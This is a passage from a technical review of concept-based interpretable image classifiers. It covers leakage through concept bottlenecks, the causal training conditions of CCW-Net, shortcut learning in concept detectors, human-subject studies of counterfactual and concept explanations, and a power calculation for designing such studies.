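The eight clothing concepts can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, so even the true concepts give only 60.0% accuracy. A simple bottleneck reached 91.2%, so at least 31.2 points came from information the concepts aren't supposed to contain. As the team corrected more concepts, the bottleneck's accuracy fell towards 60%.

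When CREAM used only its concepts, it reached 57.1% and showed no leakage by this measure. Without the restriction on which concepts feed each label, leakage was 30.3 points, or 7.6 if the values of mutually exclusive concepts had to add up to 1.

This measure misses leakage when the concepts are complete. After the team added three concepts for the season in which people wear each item, every label could be identified from the true concepts. No model can exceed 100% accuracy, so Λ would be zero however much hidden information the concepts carried.

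Park uses two tests that avoid this problem. One shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that they no longer match what the pictures show, and retrains the model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. On small photographs in 100 classes, the latent-class model and the 0-or-1 bottleneck both fell to 1% accuracy, the same as guessing. A "label-free" bottleneck, which takes its concept scores from CLIP, still reached 65.3%. This is about the same as with correct concepts, so its concepts were evidently just carrying other information.

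The other test reveals the true concepts and checks whether accuracy improves. On photographs in ten classes, revealing 50 of the 143 concepts raised the latent-class model's accuracy from 87.7% to 89.9% but lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%.

Passing only 0s and 1s to the label prevents most hidden signals from getting through, but it can also lower accuracy. When Park trained a small network from scratch on the 100 classes, it scored 38.0% with the 0-or-1 bottleneck and 39.3% with one that passed probabilities. Another remedy is to train the two parts of the model separately, so that the concept detectors never learn which signals would help to predict the label. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a method that reduces leakage by estimating how uncertain each concept prediction is.

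Some designs instead pass the extra information through a separate, explicit path called a *side-channel*. Adding one raised CREAM's accuracy on the incomplete clothing concepts from 57.1% to 92.4%. A side-channel is more transparent than leakage, but the concepts no longer explain the whole decision. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore switch the side-channel off at random during training and measure what share of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts. If the share is close to zero, correcting a concept has no effect on the label. They point out that De Felice and colleagues also let their model carry unnamed information, in the lists U_i, but don't measure how much the label depends on it.

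### Training concepts to carry the decision

A model can predict its concepts accurately and still base its label on something else. CCW-Net, a design by Rountree and colleagues, is meant to prevent this. It keeps an existing network up to its last internal layer and adds an encoder and a new output stage, h. The encoder produces one vector, M_j, for each concept. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe how the concept appears. The output stage then computes the label from these vectors alone.

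Let h(0) be the output when every vector is zero, and let Δ_j be the change from h(0) when only concept j has its actual vector. Training penalises departures from three conditions.

- *Necessity*: if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that means "present" should leave the output unchanged.
- *Sufficiency*: the present concepts should account for the correct output Y, so that h(0) + Σ Δ_j = Y, where the sum covers only those concepts.
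- *Independence*: the effects should add up, so that h(M) − h(0) = Σ Δ_j over all concepts.

For example, suppose the score for a species is 0.1 with no concepts. A yellow belly alone raises it by 0.3 and a pointed beak alone by 0.6. If both together give 1.0, the effects are additive, and if the correct score is 1.0, they are also sufficient. An optional fourth penalty prevents one concept from accounting for the whole effect.

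The necessity condition is unusual because it adds an absent concept and requires the score to stay the same, whereas a cause is normally necessary if removing it would remove the effect. This could make the model worse at using corrections, since a person who points out a missed concept makes this kind of change. The condition also conflicts with cases where absence is evidence. Park's model recognised a bank swallow almost entirely from features the bird lacked, such as black wings. If switching on "black wings" had no effect on the score, the model couldn't use their absence.

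#### The bird results

On CUB, Rountree and colleagues set each concept to "absent" in turn and recorded how much the output changed. In CCW-Net, the concepts labelled present accounted for 91.3% of the total change, compared with 41.6% in a simple bottleneck. Both models predicted the concepts accurately (99.6% and 97.7%).

These figures don't measure the effect of the three conditions, because the team trained the bird models without them. The difference comes from the architecture. In CCW-Net, a vector of length zero adds nothing to the output stage's weighted sum, and training pushes the vectors of absent concepts towards zero. In the simple bottleneck, setting an absent concept to zero can have an effect only if the model had given it a value above zero. The remaining 58.4% therefore measures the effect of these leftover values, which could contain leaked information. A 0-or-1 bottleneck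 would probably do much better on this test.

The 41.6% is also less of a problem than it seems, because only about seven of the 112 concepts are present in a typical picture, so a present concept still has roughly ten times as much effect as an absent one. The concept accuracies are probably too high, because the underlying network had already been trained on about 80% of the test pictures.

The three conditions have been properly tested only on control tasks. For a simulated aircraft following another, the present concepts carried 94.5% of the effect with the penalties and 88.1% without them. A placebo concept that the team added still carried 28.2% of the effect with the penalties, compared with 98.2% without them. In a larger version of the model, the share carried by the present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6% when 10% of the concept labels were wrong, while concept accuracy hardly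 changed.

All these effects describe CCW-Net, which replaces the original network's output stage and trains the replacement on the task. The new stage may therefore use different information from the original. To use these effects to explain a classifier already in use, an auditor would have to show that both models respond the same way to the same edits. Otherwise, the explanation applies only if the owner switches to CCW-Net.

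### How the network reads a concept

A graph of concepts doesn't control how the network reads each concept from the pixels. If the horned animals in the training photographs usually stand on grass, the detector for "horns" may respond to grass. The equations then pass this error on. In the example with A + B, reading A as 1 when it is 0.3 raises the score by 1.05 instead of 0.7.

De Felice and colleagues saw this problem with their coloured digits. The odd digits were green in training, but in the test the even ones were, and every model they tried failed, including their own. Their graph had no arrow between colour and oddness, but the networks that predicted the concepts had learned the colour shortcut. Chen and Zhao reversed the link between digits and colours in a similar test, and concept accuracy fell from over 92% to below 40%. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* cites earlier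 work by Margeloiu and colleagues that found bottleneck models learning features unrelated to the useful concepts.

The graph may still limit the damage once somebody corrects a concept. When De Felice and colleagues supplied the true digit, their model's accuracy at telling odd from even rose to about 90%, a larger improvement than in any rival. But the digit completely determines the answer, so a model that relied on it alone would score 100%. The test also needed a person to read the digit, which was the hard part.

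Named concepts also make some mistakes visible. A person who sees "horns: present" beside a photograph of a hornless cow knows that something is wrong, while an ordinary network would show only the label. But named concepts don't reveal a shortcut when it gives the right answer. On a typical photograph of a horned cow on grass, "horns: present" is correct even if the detector used the grass instead of the horns.

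Another partial defence is to keep the concepts separate inside the network. In CREAM, the internal numbers for one concept correlate strongly with each other and only weakly with those for unrelated concepts. This is evidence that the concepts have separate channels, but a "horns" channel that carried only information about grass would look just as separate.

The direct remedy is to audit each concept detector as a classifier, using counterfactual images. To test a "horns" detector, the auditor would change the grass to sand, keep the animal the same, and check whether the detector's output changes. If it does, the developer could retrain the detector on images that combine horns and backgrounds at random, as Sauer and Geiger did for shape.

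## Testing whether people understand the classifier better

If a classifier is interpretable, people who see its concepts or a set of edited pictures should better understand what its labels depend on. Researchers can test this only by showing people the explanations, asking them about the classifier and comparing their answers with the truth. They also need a comparison group, because people learn a lot from ordinary pictures and the labels a classifier gives them. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* that Twitter's own users discovered that the site's image-cropping program favoured white people.

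### Two animals with planted biases

Nobody knows for certain what a classifier trained on photographs relies on, so people's answers about it usually can't be checked. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) avoids this problem with a program that draws two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always points outwards, and the other points inwards in a Peeky and outwards in a Stretchy. The program also controls the colour of the animal and background, the roundness of the blocks, and the animal's posture and position. Because the animals are invented, participants have no prior beliefs about them, whereas in an earlier study of heatmaps some participants started reasoning about horse-riding equipment.

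For the main study, Sixt and colleagues made the two animals' leg positions overlap slightly, so that some positions were equally likely in both. Within this range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped to tell them apart. Block shape also differed between the animals, but only at leg positions that already identified the animal. Background and posture were unrelated to the animal.

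A classifier may ignore a planted bias, so the team checked what theirs had learned by comparing its output for pairs of pictures that differed in one factor.

| Factor changed | Labels that changed | Median change in raw score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bend of the spine | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
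| Sideways rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The figure for leg position is close to its maximum of about 50%. A classifier that used only the legs would change its label about half the time, because about half of new leg positions belong to the same animal as the original position.

R² is the share of the variation in the score's change that a straight-line rule can predict from the change in a factor. It separates the planted biases from the other factors, unlike the share of changed labels, which was almost as high for bending the spine as for altering the block shape. For colour, R² is 0.75, because making an animal redder usually moves the score towards "Stretchy" and making it bluer usually moves it back. A new background also moves the score, but knowing whether it became redder or bluer barely helps predict the direction. Sixt and colleagues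 therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

This rule is reasonable, but R² would miss some systematic effects. If bending the spine either way made "Peeky" more likely, a linear fit could show no relationship. Also, a background that changes 2.6% of labels is not strictly irrelevant, so a participant had some reason to call it relevant.

### What people found with each explanation

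The team recruited 240 people online, most of whom were not experts in machine learning, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 80. Each group saw 50 pictures.

- The *sorted grid* showed ordinary pictures in five columns, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy", according to the classifier's score.
- The *counterfactual explanations* had the same layout, but each row showed one animal changing gradually as an edit pushed the score from one end to the other.
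- The *highlighted patterns* were example pictures with marked regions, which showed where patterns that a program had found inside the network were active.

Participants watched three training videos and passed comprehension tests. They then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier and gave reasons. They earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer. The team discarded 48 responses with copied text or serious misunderstandings, leaving 192. The table shows the share of correct answers.

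| Attribute | Sorted grid | Counterfactual explanations | Highlighted patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, people did about as well with the counterfactual explanations as with the plain grid, and the difference of 3.7 points was not statistically significant. The counterfactual explanations made people better at recognising the influence of legs and colour but worse at dismissing the background. These three differences were significant, though the team had not planned to test attributes separately. On average, people were right about the three relevant attributes 91% of the time with the counterfactual explanations and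 79% with the grid. However, they more often mistook the two irrelevant attributes for relevant ones, and were right about those 75% of the time, compared with 83% with the grid.

The written answers help to explain both effects. Some participants expected a rule without exceptions, so they decided that colour was irrelevant as soon as they saw a blue Stretchy, and most of them missed the colour bias. Others noticed that a Peeky was only "more likely to be blue". The false alarms about the background came from a small fault in the edits, which slightly changed the background colour. The average change was only 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for leg position, but 21 people noticed it and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

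People shown the highlighted patterns did worse than guessing. Most of them called the background relevant. Answering "relevant" to every question would have scored 60%. As with heatmaps, a highlighted region that covers the whole animal can't show whether its colour, shape or legs matter.

The grid is a hard baseline to beat, but it leaves room for improvement. In Schuessler and colleagues' earlier study of 30 people, 43% found a colour bias with a larger grid. In a preliminary test for the 2022 study, 49% did.

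### How far the result reaches

The study gives good reason not to assume that edited pictures explain more than ordinary ones. It doesn't show that the two are equally good, because groups of 60 to 70 people are too small to detect a difference of a few points reliably.

The study also tested only one way of making the edits. The classifier's own network could run backwards to produce pictures, so the edits followed its internal features exactly. This was a favourable condition, because a separate generator working on photographs would probably introduce more stray changes in the background than the 0.045 found here.

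The edits followed no causal graph and changed legs, colour and shape together, so nobody saw what happened when the colour changed and the legs stayed the same. The drawing program could have produced such pictures with the background exactly fixed, but the team used them only to measure the true influences. It is still unknown whether people would learn more from one-factor edits, or how well developers or doctors would do, since they know their pictures better and can ask for further edits.

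### Classifiers with named concepts

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 705 people across two studies. One study asked participants to tell apart two species of sparrow, and the other to recognise fraudulent emails. Participants either worked alone or saw the model's label, its label and six concepts, or concepts they could also correct. The model was right on eight of each person's ten items. The table shows how often the participants' final answers were right.

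| Help from the model | Sparrows | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 76% |
| Label only | 79% | 81% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 83% |
| Label and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without help, but not than people who saw only the label. They also barely beat the model, which would have scored 80% by itself. Participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones, so they made corrections sensibly but left most errors in place.

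About a third of those who could correct concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just significantly above that of the label-only group. This comparison is weak because people who make corrections may be more careful, and there was no similar way to exclude less careful people from the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, but care may matter more with unfamiliar birds.

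These scores also measure something different from Sixt and colleagues' task. A list that includes "striped chest" tells people where to look on a sparrow, so they could get better at recognising sparrows without learning anything about the model's mistakes. The emails provide more direct evidence. When the model's label was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The corresponding difference for sparrows was not significant.

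### Studies with physicians

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten skin images, seven of which the model had classified correctly. The participants were right 78% of the time. All of them saw the concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped.

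The doctors' corrections to the concepts are more informative. Seven doctors made 93 corrections, but only 14 changed the model's label, which suggests that the doctors and the model gave weight to different concepts. Doctors agreed with the model 82% of the time on images where they corrected nothing, and with its original label 66% of the time on images where they corrected something. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections help people trust the model only as much as it deserves. The doctors may instead have corrected the concepts because they already disagreed with the label.

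*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) uses a better comparison. Ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina without help, then with the model's label and confidence, and then also with boxes around the most influential regions. This separates the effect of the explanation from that of the label. But the study had only six readers, three of whom co-wrote the paper, and the team did not formally calculate how many it needed. Such weaknesses are common. A 2026 review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rates the vast majority of studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

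#### Realistic pictures can still explain nothing

Many studies of edited pictures ask experts whether the pictures look real. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) showed ophthalmologists and AI researchers two real photographs of the retina and one edited one. The participants picked out the edited one 36.3% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded edited photographs for diabetic eye disease almost as accurately as real ones (78% against 81%). For this test, the team had chosen edited photographs that most participants in the first test had taken for real.

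The first test measures realism, and the second measures whether the edits contain recognisable signs of disease. The doctors answer no questions about the classifier in either test. If the classifier relied partly on the brightness of the photograph, and the edits added convincing lesions while slightly darkening the picture, the pictures could pass both tests without any doctor noticing the change in brightness. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also doesn't test whether people understand the classifier. Its 34 participants judged whether edited faces and animals looked real and still belonged to the original class, but not what the classifier used.

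*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing understanding. Pathologists used a checklist to record which tissue features appeared or disappeared as an edit changed a classifier's answer. For a genetic marker of bowel cancer, they reported changes in the glands and mucus that fit what is known about the disease. That agreement is encouraging, but the pathologists may have seen what they expected to see, and the study included no planted bias to check for this. Many of the edits also changed the colour of the stain, which varies between hospitals. A separate calculation attributed 1.1 points of a typical 8.9-point rise in the score to staining. In a realism test, the raters mistook 41.7% of the artificial images for real ones, but this does not measure whether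 they understood the role of the stain.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* leaves the question of whether clinicians find its pictures useful for auditing to future work.

### A workable study design

To test whether one-factor counterfactual images help people find shortcuts, a team could use drawn scenes, or objects pasted onto backgrounds, to train several classifiers with different planted biases and some with none. *DEXTER* (2025) similarly asked 100 online workers to judge reports about classifiers trained with and without gender bias. Before recruiting anyone, the team should use matched pairs to measure the size and direction of each factor's true influence, and leave out borderline factors.

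One group sees a sorted grid of images as the baseline, and another sees the one-factor images. Both get the same number of pictures and equally good instructions. A third group could see edits from a search that doesn't use a causal graph, to test whether the graph helps. If any group sees the classifier's labels, every group needs to see them.

Participants judge equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant factors, so answering "relevant" every time scores only 50%. The team reports missed influences and false alarms separately. Participants then predict the classifier's label for new pictures in which the factors conflict, such as a cow on sand. Sixt and colleagues note that *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used a prediction task for counterfactual explanations, and that such tasks can be very hard. The team asks separate questions about trust, because people in Sixt and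 colleagues' pilot studies considered a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) likewise treats trust, understanding of the model, understanding of the explanation and influence on decisions as separate measures.

**Sample size.** For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

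n = 16 · (s/d)²

people, where s is the standard deviation of individual scores. If s is 20 points, a difference of 10 points requires 64 people per group, and a difference of 5 points requires 256. Detecting the 3.7 points between the grid and the edits in Sixt and colleagues' study would take about 470. A pilot study can estimate s, and asking each person about more classifiers usually lowers it. The team should also recruit extra people, since Sixt and colleagues discarded a fifth of their completed responses, and should fix the exclusion rules and main comparisons in advance.

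Few teams can recruit 64 radiologists per group, so a study with physicians is more practical if each person tries every kind of explanation, in varying order. This also keeps differences between individuals from affecting the comparison. Each explanation then needs a different classifier with a different planted bias, because a doctor who has found a shortcut once will look for it again. Sixt and colleagues estimate that an online study comparing one method with the grid costs about £1,400 with lay participants.
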